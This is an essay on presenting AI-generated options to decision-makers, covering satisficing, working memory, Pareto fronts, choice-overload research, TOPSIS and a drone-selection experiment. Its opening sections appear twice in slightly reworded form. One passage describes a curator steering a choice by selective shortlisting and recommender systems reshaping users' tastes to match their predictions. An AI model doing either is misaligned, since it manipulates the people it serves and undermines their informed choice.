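# How to present many AI-generated options to human decision-makers

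## The problem of many AI-generated options

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce plans, designs and proposals faster than people can read them. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes, summarises and answers questions, can draft dozens of flood plans for a town in the time an engineer needs to study one. Each draft is an option, one candidate that a decision-maker could choose. Nobody can give every option a fair reading, so a curator must select a shortlist, the few options that the decision-maker sees. The curator may be a colleague, a committee, a piece of software or the same AI that wrote the drafts. The curator's work should be judged by whether it improves the decision and by which options it excludes.

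In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, the philosopher Villiger (2026) says that AI adds options in two ways. It can find existing options, such as all the restaurants within ten minutes' walk, and it can propose options that people had not identified, as it does in drug development. A proposed drug still has to go through laboratory tests, so checking an option can take a great deal of work even when generating it took almost none.

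The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that an abundance of information creates a shortage of attention, because information uses up its recipients' attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Most of the burden falls on the reader, not the producer. Simon concluded that a computer or a new department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An LLM that writes 300 plans and forwards them all fails this test, because reading them at ten minutes each would take fifty hours. The same LLM passes if it reads all 300 and forwards only the right six.

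### Where a curator acts

A curator can shape the decision at four stages. Generation determines which options are available, so if the instructions ask for flood walls, none of the drafts will include moving the houses. Filtering removes some of the options. Comparison sets the remaining options side by side and requires criteria, which are measures such as cost or risk on which one option can do better than another. Description turns each option into the sentence, figure or map that the decision-maker sees. Later stages cannot correct mistakes made in earlier ones. For example, if a filter removes a good plan, comparing the remaining plans carefully will not bring it back.

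An invented case makes the stages easier to follow. A town has six flood plans, and its engineers have scored each on three criteria.

| Plan | Cost (£m) | Homes protected | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 900 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 1,200 | 5 |
| C | 65 | 1,100 | 6 |
| D | 25 | 500 | 2 |
| E | 45 | 850 | 4 |
| F | 90 | 1,250 | 9 |

Few readers could look away from the table and say which plan is best, or repeat more than a handful of its numbers, even though it has only eighteen.

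### How much a person can hold in mind

Psychologists have tried for seventy years to measure the limit of working memory, which keeps information available while a person thinks. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words, and for many materials the figure was near seven. The limit seemed to depend on the number of "chunks", or familiar units, and hardly at all on how much information each chunk carried. People can therefore remember more by packing more information into each chunk. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practiced renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row.

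A summary shortens a plan in much the same way, so "the cheap one" can stand for thirty pages. But nobody can recover the thirty pages from those three words, whereas Smith could convert each name back into the exact digits.

Later work put the limit lower. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that kept people from grouping or rehearsing the items and estimated a limit of three to five chunks, about four on average. The number is still debated. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared the estimate of four with a rival estimate of seven in five experiments. Two of their tasks gave estimates one unit apart. The researchers suggest that people use one unit in the lower-scoring task to remember what to do, which leaves fewer for what they saw. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether that unit is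 counted.

Cowan's figure of four and Miller's figure of seven are not evidence that a shortlist should hold four or seven options. Cowan deliberately excluded tasks in which the items stay visible while people answer, as they do in a printed table, and Miller warned against treating every seven in psychology as the same limit. The memory limit matters when the options are long documents and the reader has to remember the details of one while reading the next. A good table removes much of that burden whatever the set size (the number of options shown at once). Whether a larger set size makes people choose worse is a separate question, and in experiments the effect varies a good deal with the situation.

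### Good enough, and other shortcuts

Memory is only part of the difficulty. Textbook rational choice requires a person to know every option, foresee the consequences of each and rank them all on one scale. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) reported no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do these computations, or could.

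## The problem of many AI-generated options

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce plans, designs and proposals faster than people can read them. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions, can draft dozens of flood plans for a town in the time an engineer needs to study one. Each draft is an option that a decision-maker could choose. Nobody can give every option a fair reading, so a curator has to narrow them to a shortlist, the few options that the decision-maker sees. The curator may be a colleague, a committee, a piece of software or the same AI that wrote the drafts. It matters both whether the curator's work improves the decision and which options it removes.

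*AI-assisted rational decision-making*, by the philosopher Villiger (2026), describes two ways AI adds options. AI can find existing options, such as all the restaurants within ten minutes' walk, and it can propose options that people had not identified, as it does in drug development. A proposed drug still has to go through laboratory tests, so checking an option can be expensive even when generating it costs almost nothing.

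The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Most of the burden falls on the reader, not the producer. Simon drew the design rule that a computer or a new department reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An LLM that writes 300 plans and forwards them all fails that test badly, because at ten minutes a plan it gives somebody fifty hours of reading. The same LLM passes if it reads the 300 and forwards six, though the town still needs it to choose the right six.

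### Where a curator acts

A curator can shape the decision at four stages: generation, filtering, comparison and description. Generation determines which options are available. For example, an AI told to propose flood walls will not suggest moving the houses. Filtering reduces the number of options. In comparison, the curator evaluates the remaining options side by side, using criteria such as cost or risk. Description turns each option into the sentence, figure or map that the decision-maker sees. Later stages cannot repair errors made in earlier ones, so even the most careful comparison will not bring back a plan that was filtered out.

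An invented case makes this easier to follow. A town has six flood plans, and its engineers have scored each on three criteria.

| Plan | Cost (£m) | Homes protected | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 900 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 1,200 | 5 |
| C | 65 | 1,100 | 6 |
| D | 25 | 500 | 2 |
| E | 45 | 850 | 4 |
| F | 90 | 1,250 | 9 |

Eighteen numbers are not many. Even so, few readers could look away from the table and repeat more than a handful of them.

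### How much a person can hold in mind

Psychologists have been trying for seventy years to measure the limit of working memory, which keeps information available while a person thinks. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words, and for many materials the figure was near seven. The limit seemed to depend on the number of "chunks", or familiar units, and hardly at all on how much information each one carried. People can therefore remember more by putting more information into each chunk. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practiced renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row.

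A summary shortens a plan in much the same way, so "the cheap one" can stand for thirty pages. Unlike Smith, who could recover the exact digits from each name, a reader can't recover the thirty pages from those three words.

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, later put the limit lower, at three to five chunks and about four on average, based on experiments that kept people from grouping or rehearsing the items. Researchers still disagree about the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare the estimate of four with a rival estimate of seven. Two of their tasks gave capacity estimates one unit apart. They suggest that people doing the lower-scoring task use one unit to remember what to do, which leaves fewer for what they saw, so the estimate depends partly on whether that unit is counted.

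Neither Cowan's limit of four items nor Miller's seven establishes how many options a shortlist should hold. Cowan excluded tasks in which the items stay visible while people answer, as they do in a printed table. Miller warned against treating every seven in psychology as the same limit. The memory limit matters when the options are long documents and the reader has to remember the details of one while reading the next. A good table removes much of that burden. Whether showing more options at once makes people choose worse is a separate question, and the effects found in experiments vary a good deal with the situation.

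### Good enough, and other shortcuts

Textbook rational choice requires a person to know every option, foresee the consequences of each and rank them all on one scale. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) objected that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do these computations, or could. They can, however, look for an option that is good enough. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described this procedure, which he had named satisficing. The decision-maker forms an idea of how good an option ought to be, searches, and takes the first option that reaches that level.

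Accepting the first good-enough option can greatly shorten a search. Simon estimated that in two chess positions, a player who looks for a clearly winning line instead of the best one can cut about 10²⁴ legal sixteen-move sequences to fewer than 100. But the outcome then depends on the order of the search, so whoever orders the list influences the decision. Suppose the mayor will accept any flood plan that costs at most £50m and protects at least 800 homes. Reading from the top of the table, the mayor stops at A. Reading from the bottom, the mayor rejects F and stops at E, which costs more than A, takes longer to build and protects fewer homes.

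Simon used a house sale to work out when a search should stop. Each day, the owner sets a lowest acceptable price. The best such price for today equals what the owner can expect to get if the house stays unsold tonight and the owner sets every later price optimally. Computing it requires the probability of every offer on every later day. Real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in. Villiger applies similar reasoning to AI-generated lists. It is rational to choose from a list that may lack the best option once the best option on the list is worth more than the expected result of searching further, minus search costs. Villiger concedes that people seldom know these quantities. The argument also depends on the strong assumptions that the AI is unbiased and that users can roughly judge its accuracy.

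Simon also distinguished all the options open to a person from the subset the person considers. If nothing in the subset is good enough, the person can look for more. A shortlist is such a subset, chosen by someone else. A decision-maker who dislikes everything on it can widen the search only if the curator has kept the other options available.

People also narrow a set of options one criterion at a time, a habit that the psychologist Amos Tversky named elimination by aspects in 1972. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who drops every hotel below three stars, then every hotel too far from the beach, and continues until one remains. People rely more on such shortcuts as the number of options grows. In the flood case, a council that first drops every plan above £50m keeps A, D and E, while one that first drops every plan below 1,000 homes keeps B,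 C and F, so the two lists have no plan in common. The first council also rejects B for being £10m over its limit, without considering whether 300 more homes than A might be worth the extra cost.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

A more cautious way to cut the list is to remove only dominated options. One option dominates another if it matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. B dominates C because it is £5m cheaper, protects 100 more homes and takes a year less. A dominates E in the same way. Nobody who cares only about these three criteria has a reason to pick C or E, whatever weight they give to money, homes or time. No other plan dominates A, B, D or F, and these four form the Pareto front.

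This test is appealing because it doesn't require deciding how much of one criterion makes up for a lack of another. Simon gave the example of a person comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, which have no common unit. The person can rank one job above the other only if it is better on every criterion, so the ordering is partial.

However, the test quickly becomes less selective as criteria are added. If 100 options have random scores and the criteria are unrelated, an average of about 5 options will be on the Pareto front with two criteria, about 14 with three, and about 44 with five. Unless options tie exactly, adding a criterion can bring options onto the front but can't remove any. A curator who measures everything will therefore end up with a shortlist nearly as long as the original list.

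Moving from one plan to another within the front always improves one criterion and worsens another. A costs £15m more than D, takes a year longer and protects 400 more homes, at £37,500 per extra home. B costs £20m more than A, takes two years longer and protects 300 more homes, at about £67,000 each. F costs £30m more than B, takes four years longer and protects 50 more homes, at £600,000 each. These figures do not determine which plan is best, and Villiger argues more generally that when the values of the options do not determine the rational choice, an AI's help does not change that. But the figures do make F look like a plan that a sensible curator would drop to save the council's time.

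Then an engineer visits the site and finds that one of the fifty extra "homes" is a hospital. The software had counted buildings, and no criterion recorded what the buildings were used for.

Simon observed that decision-makers can find either the best answer in a simplified world or a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. Computing a Pareto front is an example of the first approach. The result is exact for the recorded criteria but leaves out everything else.

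### How a shortlist or summary can fail

A shortlist or summary can fail the decision-maker by omitting a good option, misdescribing one, or letting its curator steer the choice.

Dropping F is an omission. The council sees A, B and D, all of them reasonable, and cannot tell from the page that a fourth plan would have kept the hospital dry. F survived the dominance test, but a human removed it after judging its value for money. If the hospital had stood on land that C protects and B does not, the dominance test would have removed C automatically, and the curator could have defended the cut as pure logic. A record of the rejected plans, with the reason for each rejection, would at least give somebody a chance to notice such an omission.

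A summary can misdescribe options even when it includes all of them. It might give B's building time as three years instead of five, an error that anyone can catch by checking the engineers' table. It might also list F as "1,250 homes protected" and leave out the hospital, in which case checking the summary against the table would find nothing wrong. Even when the facts are complete, wording or emphasis can change how people judge an option, which is called framing. Suppose 1,300 homes are at risk. F then protects 4% more homes than B, and it also halves the number of homes left exposed, from 100 to 50. Both statements are true, but a council could easily view F more favorably after reading one than after reading the other.

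Steering is harder to catch because the bias is in which options are shown, and every statement about them can be accurate. A curator who wants the council to choose B can present only B, C and F. B then looks like the obvious choice, because C is worse on every criterion and F costs 50% more. The council never sees A, so it can't consider whether A would be good enough for £20m less.

An AI system can also steer people without scheming. Villiger discusses an argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin about recommender systems, such as the software that suggests films on a streaming service. Such a system can become more accurate by predicting a viewer's tastes better, or by changing those tastes until they fit its predictions. A viewer who keeps choosing from the suggested films, because looking further isn't worth the effort, may come to like that sort of film through exposure alone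 and then report being happy with the suggestions. For the same reason, a decision-maker's satisfaction with a shortlist is rather weak evidence that the shortlist was good.

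## Experiments on how many options are too many

In the best-known experiment on set size, reported in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale Californian grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. According to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. That works out to about two buyers per hundred passers-by for the larger display and twelve for the smaller one.

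Researchers use the term "choice overload" for when having too many options makes people choose worse, like their choice less or choose nothing. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes an experiment in which Iyengar and Lepper offered people either 6 or 30 chocolates. The people offered 30 enjoyed making the choice more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, while the people offered 6 rated theirs 6.3. At the end, 48% of the people offered 6 chocolates took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 12% of those offered 30.

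Neither experiment measured whether people picked the jam or chocolate that suited them best. Buying no jam is also harmless, but a council that rejects six flood plans still has to deal with the risk of flooding.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. To compare results across experiments, they divided the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation. A positive number means choice overload, and a negative one means that people did better with more options. The effect was 0.77 in the jam experiment and 0.88 in the chocolate experiment. The average over all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

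Direct attempts to repeat the famous results had also failed. Scheibehenne reran the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder found no difference with chocolates. Across the whole collection, journal articles reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts, and older studies reported more than recent ones. One would expect both patterns if surprising early results were easier to publish.

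The results varied more than chance would explain, which suggests that the average is near zero because effects in opposite directions cancel, rather than because set size never matters. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 95% of them lie between −0.66 (serious overload) and 0.70 (a large benefit from extra options). However, most of this spread disappeared when the researchers dropped the six highest and six lowest results.

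Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, went looking for the situations. They analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants and found four conditions that make overload more likely:

- **Choice set complexity:** the options are hard to compare, for instance because none of them is clearly best.
- **Decision task difficulty:** the task itself is demanding, for instance because time is short.
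- **Preference uncertainty:** people do not know what they want.
- **Decision goal:** people mainly want to get the decision over with little effort.

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of set size was significant.

Some experiments in the earlier collection had already suggested this. In one, people chose among 6 or 30 pencils, and the effect was −0.12 when each pencil had one listed attribute and 0.81 when each had six. Thirty pencils with one attribute each give people 30 facts to read, while six pencils with six attributes each give them 36. The trouble may therefore have been information overload, or more information than people can process in the time available. In another experiment, the effect was 0.08 when people chose chocolates at leisure and 1.21 when they had to hurry, although each comparison had only 21 people.

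People who already know what they like tend to do better with a larger set, since they can look for it and ignore the rest. Experimenters therefore often use unfamiliar products or remove the familiar ones, so their results apply best to people who don't already have a favorite.

Choice overload can be real even if its average effect is zero. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction first rises with the number of options and then falls, and that the peak depends on the situation. For example, people in a hurry might be happiest with 10 options and people with time with 20, with satisfaction dropping equally fast on either side of each peak. The hurried people would then prefer 6 options, which is 4 away from their ideal, to 24, which is 14 away. The others would prefer 24 to 6 by the same margin.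 A researcher who pooled equal numbers of each group would find no effect, even though everyone in the experiment has a point beyond which more options make them less satisfied.

Zhang and Xu prove that one particular pattern of conflicting results can arise only if satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, and the peak moves. They find that pattern in the existing experiments. If the peak moves, the number of options alone should predict very little, which also explains a result in the first meta-analysis. Scheibehenne and colleagues tried to predict the amount of overload from the size of the large set, and even a curve that could bend explained only 2% of the variation.

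The dispute continues. Zhang and Xu list later meta-analytic work on both sides, and *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* states that many replications followed the jam experiment. But for a curator, the four conditions are more useful than either average. These conditions come from the same experiments they explain, so a large new experiment that varied all four would be better evidence.

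### Sixty recommendations from ChatGPT

Most of these experiments used products on a table or a screen, with no adviser. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions with ChatGPT*, tested whether people react differently when a long list comes from an AI. Researchers usually treat 24 or 30 options as enough to cause overload. In the first two of their five studies, people responded well to as many as 60 recommendations from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In the next two, which compared ChatGPT with a human adviser, people preferred more options when they came from ChatGPT, but not necessarily when they came from a person. In the fifth study, people generally preferred ChatGPT as the adviser, particularly for long lists.

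Kim and colleagues measured how satisfied people were with the recommendations and whether they intended to buy. They explain the result by suggesting that a long list makes ChatGPT's information seem more accurate. That is a little worrying, because an LLM can recommend 60 hotels as easily as 6, and the length of the list is no evidence that any of them is good.

Satisfaction is weak evidence of a good choice with a long list, as it is with a shortlist. Someone may be delighted with a list of 60 hotels after reading only the first ten. To find out whether the other 50 helped, a researcher would need to know which hotel would have suited each person best and how often people found theirs.

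If people take a long list as a sign of accuracy, they may also resent having it shortened. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments on the negative effect of shortening ChatGPT's initial list of recommended travel options. A curator who wants to show six options may therefore do better to start with six than to show 60 and remove most of them.

### Measuring the choice itself

In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well people chose. In their first experiment, 17 people rated a large pool of posters and later picked one from sets of 6, 12, 16 or 24. The researchers compared the rating of the chosen poster with the highest rating in the set. Some sets contained only posters the person had rated highly, much as a good recommender system would offer, and others contained only posters the person had rated low.

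People found the attractive sets more enjoyable and more satisfying to choose from. They also decided faster (5.9 seconds on average, versus 7.4) and looked at a smaller share of the posters (69% versus 81%). But their choices fell further short of the best poster in the set, and this gap was wider in larger sets.

Part of that shortfall comes from the scoring method. The best poster in a set of 24 is usually better than the best in a set of 6, so a person can pick equally good posters from both sets and still score worse on the larger one. The ratings in the attractive sets were also more spread out, so a careless pick lowered the score more in those sets.

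The second experiment, with 28 people, avoids the problem of unequal ratings. Participants first bookmarked their favorite posters, then chose either from a set built around those bookmarks or from a set of similarly rated posters without any. The bookmarks reduced the time they took to choose from 6.3 seconds to 5.5, but did not improve their choices as the sets grew. Eye-tracking and brain recordings suggested that people used the bookmarks to save effort instead of comparing the remaining posters more carefully. Few people would work hard at choosing a poster in a laboratory, and a council might try harder with a flood plan. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that decision-makers will use the time a shortlist saves to study it.

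Handing the long list to another LLM does not remove the difficulty. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested language models on choosing the right answer from up to 640 candidates. Accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, across tasks and model families. Asking a model to reason step by step, criticise its own answer or compare candidates in pairs sometimes raised its accuracy, but accuracy still fell as candidates were added. Those tests of reasoning methods used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to the best current systems.

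### A model of the right set size

If the right number depends on the situation, it would help to know how. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, built a mathematical model of a person shopping with an AI assistant. It treats both the user's ideal product and every real product as directions in a space of features. The match between them is 1 if the product is exactly what the user wants, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the opposite. A search has three steps:

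1. The user describes what they want. This takes effort, at a price of *c* for each unit of information in the message, so a vague message is cheap and a precise one is expensive.
2. The AI works out what the user probably wants and draws *n* products at random from that belief.
3. The user inspects all *n* products and takes the best match. This costs *s* × ln *n*, where *s* is the price of inspection and ln is the natural logarithm.

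The aim is to make the match of the chosen product, minus both costs, as large as possible on average.

The arithmetic is easy in a small case with three features and a user who says nothing. The match of a random product is then equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the best of *n* products has an average match of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). With an inspection price of 0.2, the results are:

| Products shown | Average best match | Cost of inspecting | Match minus cost |
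|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Showing eight options is best here, and showing 24 is about as good as showing three. The best number falls to three if the inspection penalty doubles to 0.4, and rises to 18 if it halves to 0.1.

The user could also describe what they want and look at a single product. Here, a message clear enough to give the AI's best guess an average match of 0.80 carries about 1.3 units of information. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the message loses 0.26 and leaves 0.54, which is better than anything in the table. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit, it leaves only 0.28, and the user would do better to say nothing and look through eight products.

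Dong and colleagues find that this trade-off holds in general. The AI should show more options when describing a preference takes the user more effort, and fewer when inspecting each option does. A larger set is therefore best when options are quick to inspect and the user cannot easily say what they want, as in window shopping. The number of options to show also grows very quickly with the number of features the user leaves open. If a shopper has not mentioned price or style and each has three possible values, covering every combination takes 9 products, and with four such features it takes 81.

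The best policy also depends on how the AI uses the user's message. If the AI draws products from its belief, a mixture of describing and inspecting is often best. If its designers let it give the message extra weight and there are very many features, the best policy is to rely entirely on whichever activity takes less effort per unit of information.

Two of the model's assumptions favor long lists. The first is that effort grows with the logarithm of the number of products, so going from 20 products to 40 adds no more effort than going from one to two. That may be about right for glancing at shoes, but the fortieth long plan takes as long to read as the first. If inspecting each product in the small case takes a flat 0.05 of effort instead, eight products take about the same effort as before, but the best number drops to five and a list of 24 leaves the user worse off than no list. The second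 assumption is that the user always finds the best match in the set. Extra options in the model can therefore tire people but never lead them to a worse choice, whereas Seo and colleagues' participants often missed the best poster.

For outputs that take long to read, such as research reports, Dong and colleagues recommend putting effort into the request and asking for a single result. This is sensible if the user can say what they want. But a council that has not decided how much a protected home is worth cannot put that in its request, and a single plan gives it nothing to compare. People may also dislike having only one option. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, an experiment on mental health self-care, people who could choose from 4 or 16 exercises appeared more likely to do an exercise than people who were given only one. They were also more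 satisfied with their decision.

### "Show three"

Designers still have to choose how many options to show, and they often do it by feel. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that the original plan was to show people six recommended items. Pilot participants said they felt overwhelmed, so the researchers cut the set to four, citing research on choice overload. Four was a reasonable choice for this study, in which every item came with an explanation to read, but the decision isn't evidence that four is right in other settings.

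There is even less evidence for a general rule of three. Most of the experiments pooled by Scheibehenne and colleagues compared about six options with 24 or more, so they cannot show whether three is better than six. Only five of the 63 comparisons had a small set of exactly three. In four of those, the larger set had 12 to 30 options and did better, though usually only slightly. The fifth compared three options with ten and found overload only when people had limited time.

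A curator can learn more from the conditions that lead to overload than from the number of options alone. If the options are quick to read and the decision-maker knows what to look for, a list of 20 may do no harm. Sorting the list into categories can also help. In an experiment with coffees, a larger set reduced satisfaction only when the options were ungrouped. Long documents, a deadline, unsettled preferences and having to justify the decision are reasons for a shorter list. Scheibehenne and colleagues found overload in an experiment on charities when people knew they would have to justify their choice.

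All four reasons apply to the flood council, so it should probably get a short list. But with a fixed limit of three, the curator would have to drop one of the four plans on the Pareto front before the council had said what it cared about. The experiments on set size don't help the curator choose which one, because they compared small sets with large ones and did not measure what people lost when the small set left out a good option.

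## Choosing among AI-generated drone designs

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) gave people a choice that came closer to having a right answer than those in the jam and chocolate experiments, which had none. It asked 160 people to pick the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16, and used a simulator to work out how each drone would perform. The participants were 29 student drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students at an American university, plus four professionals from a large aerospace company. Everyone chose from each set three times, once from interactive 3D renderings, once from performance data and once from both together. The data consisted of a spider plot, which draws a drone's figures as a polygon, and a table of seven measures, including hover time, cost and maximum lift.

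The drones came from *AircraftVerse* (2023), a dataset of 27,714 aircraft designs. SRI, the research institute that led work on the dataset, says that most existing aircraft are slight variations on a few proven models, and that AI could produce more creative designs more quickly. Of the 26 drones in the experiment, 17 had some odd feature, such as a lopsided layout or propellers at a different height from the body. An engineer who rejects every odd-looking design therefore loses much of the benefit of using AI.

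### How TOPSIS works

To say which drone was best, Xu and colleagues had to combine several criteria into one score. They used TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, which Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981. It compares each option with two imaginary ones. As *Chapter 7 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) explains, the ideal option has the best value in the set on every criterion, and the worst option has the worst value on every criterion. The calculation has four steps:

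1. Divide each value *x* by the square root of the sum of *x*² over all the options, so that seconds and dollars become comparable. Multiply the result by the weight of the criterion.
2. Put together the ideal and the worst option from these scaled values.
3. Measure each option's straight-line distance *d* from the ideal and *D* from the worst. Each distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.
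4. Compute the score, *D* / (*d* + *D*). It is 1 for an option that matches the ideal and 0 for one that matches the worst.

This example compares three invented drones on two equally weighted criteria, hover time and cost. The divisor is √(9² + 6² + 2²) = 11 for hover time, and the same formula gives 700 for cost.

| Drone | Hover (min) | Cost ($) | Scaled hover | Scaled cost | *d* | *D* | Score |
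|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 600 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Y | 6 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Z | 2 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The ideal drone hovers for nine minutes and costs $200. Y comes closest to it, so Y ranks first. But if hover time counts double, X ranks first, with a score of 0.69 to Y's 0.60. *Applying Data Driven Decision Making to rank Vocational and Educational Training Programs* (2024) warns that even a slight change in the weights can alter the ranking.

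A drone's rank can also depend on which other options are in the set. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) notes that the original method is prone to rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. Suppose a fourth drone is added that hovers for only one minute and costs $3,000. The $300 difference between X and Y is now small relative to the range of costs, and X now beats Y by 0.89 to 0.78. Removing dominated options first helps protect against this. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) applies TOPSIS only to options on the Pareto front.

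Xu and colleagues used a version called Pareto-TOPSIS, in which the winner must also be on the Pareto front. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum thrust, total cost and effective lift, which is the load a drone can carry on top of its own weight.

### Numbers against pictures

The table shows how often people picked the drone with the top score.

| Drones in set | Group | Pictures | Data | Both | Random guess |
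|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hobbyists | 14% | 93% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | Students | 10% | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| 8 | Hobbyists | 3% | 45% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Students | 1% | 47% | 34% | 12.5% |
| 16 | Hobbyists | 0% | 34% | 17% | 6.25% |
| 16 | Students | 1% | 43% | 27% | 6.25% |

People did best with data alone, in both groups and at every set size. Adding pictures to the data lowered accuracy every time, although the drop for hobbyists with 16 drones was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). With pictures alone, people did worse than chance.

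Appearance explains most of this. Xu and colleagues call a drone conventional if its propellers sit symmetrically around the body and all its parts are on one level. Of the 160 participants, between 82% and 89% chose a conventional drone from pictures alone, depending on the set. When they had data alone, 3% chose a conventional drone from a set of two, 34% from a set of eight and 11% from a set of sixteen. With both pictures and data, the shares were 36%, 44% and 46%. In the two-drone problem, 155 people chose the unconventional drone from the data alone, and 55 of them switched to the conventional one when they also had the picture.

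The top-scoring drone was an unusual one in all three sets, so a preference for ordinary drones could only lower accuracy. If one of the winners had been a plain, flat drone with six propellers, the same preference might have raised accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that pictures draw people towards conventional designs, but weaker evidence that pictures make people choose worse in general.

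Xu and colleagues also measured how widely the choices were spread, and took the low spread as a sign that people were making informed decisions. I doubt that for the pictures, where nearly nine in ten people chose the drone with the lower score.

A study of posters also found a preference for ordinary-looking designs. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters, which the researchers had made by hand to imitate an image generator's output. When the posters ranged from sparse to busy, people asked to pick their favorite chose one of the middle two 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In sets of similar posters they did so 34% of the time, but the comparison is shaky because those sets had two more posters at the same middle position, which the measure left out.

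Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average of a set and tend to favour options close to it. This explanation does not fit the drones very well, since only three of the eight drones and five of the sixteen were conventional. The participants were more likely comparing each drone with the drones they already knew.

### Did more options overwhelm people?

Xu and colleagues conclude that having many options can overwhelm engineers, and suggest that comparing 8 or 16 drones exceeds working memory. When students had data, their accuracy fell from 98% with 2 drones to 47% with 8 and 43% with 16. But guessing would be right 50% of the time with 2 drones and about 6% of the time with 16, so some of that fall would happen even if nobody felt overwhelmed.

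A simple correction for guessing assumes that a share *k* of people can identify the best drone and everyone else guesses. With *n* drones, accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, which can be solved for *k*. For students with data, *k* is 95% with two drones and 40% with both eight and sixteen. For hobbyists, *k* is 86%, 37% and 30%, but the drop from 37% to 30% reflects only three people, since 13 of the 29 were right with eight drones and 10 with sixteen. The correction is crude, because people who miss the best drone don't pick evenly among the rest. Dividing accuracy by chance makes performance on larger sets look even better. By that measure, students did 2.0 times as well as chance with two drones, 3.8 times with eight and 6.9 times with sixteen.

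The large drop from two drones to eight remains after the correction, but the design problem and the drones changed along with the set size. In the two-drone problem, the winner hovers twice as long as the other drone, lifts nearly twice as much and costs $187 less, so nobody had to make a trade-off. In the eight-drone problem, the winner costs $995, while a conventional drone hovers two seconds longer for $623 but lifts far less. A person could find the second problem harder even with only those two drones to choose from.

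The data table may also have caused mistakes, because it listed maximum lift, which includes the drone's own weight. One of the briefs asked for a wildfire-monitoring drone that could carry at least 10 kg of equipment. Seven of the eight drones have a maximum lift above 10 kg, but only two can carry 10 kg on top of their own weight. If the eight-drone problem had a similar requirement, some people may have chosen the wrong drone because they forgot to subtract its weight.

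Xu and colleagues checked whether the order of the problems mattered. About half the students saw the set of sixteen drones before the set of eight, and the order made no detectable difference. An experiment that isolates set size would have to keep the brief and the best drone the same and vary only the number of other drones. Xu and colleagues call for a more direct study of set size.

### Is it a mistake to reject an odd-looking drone?

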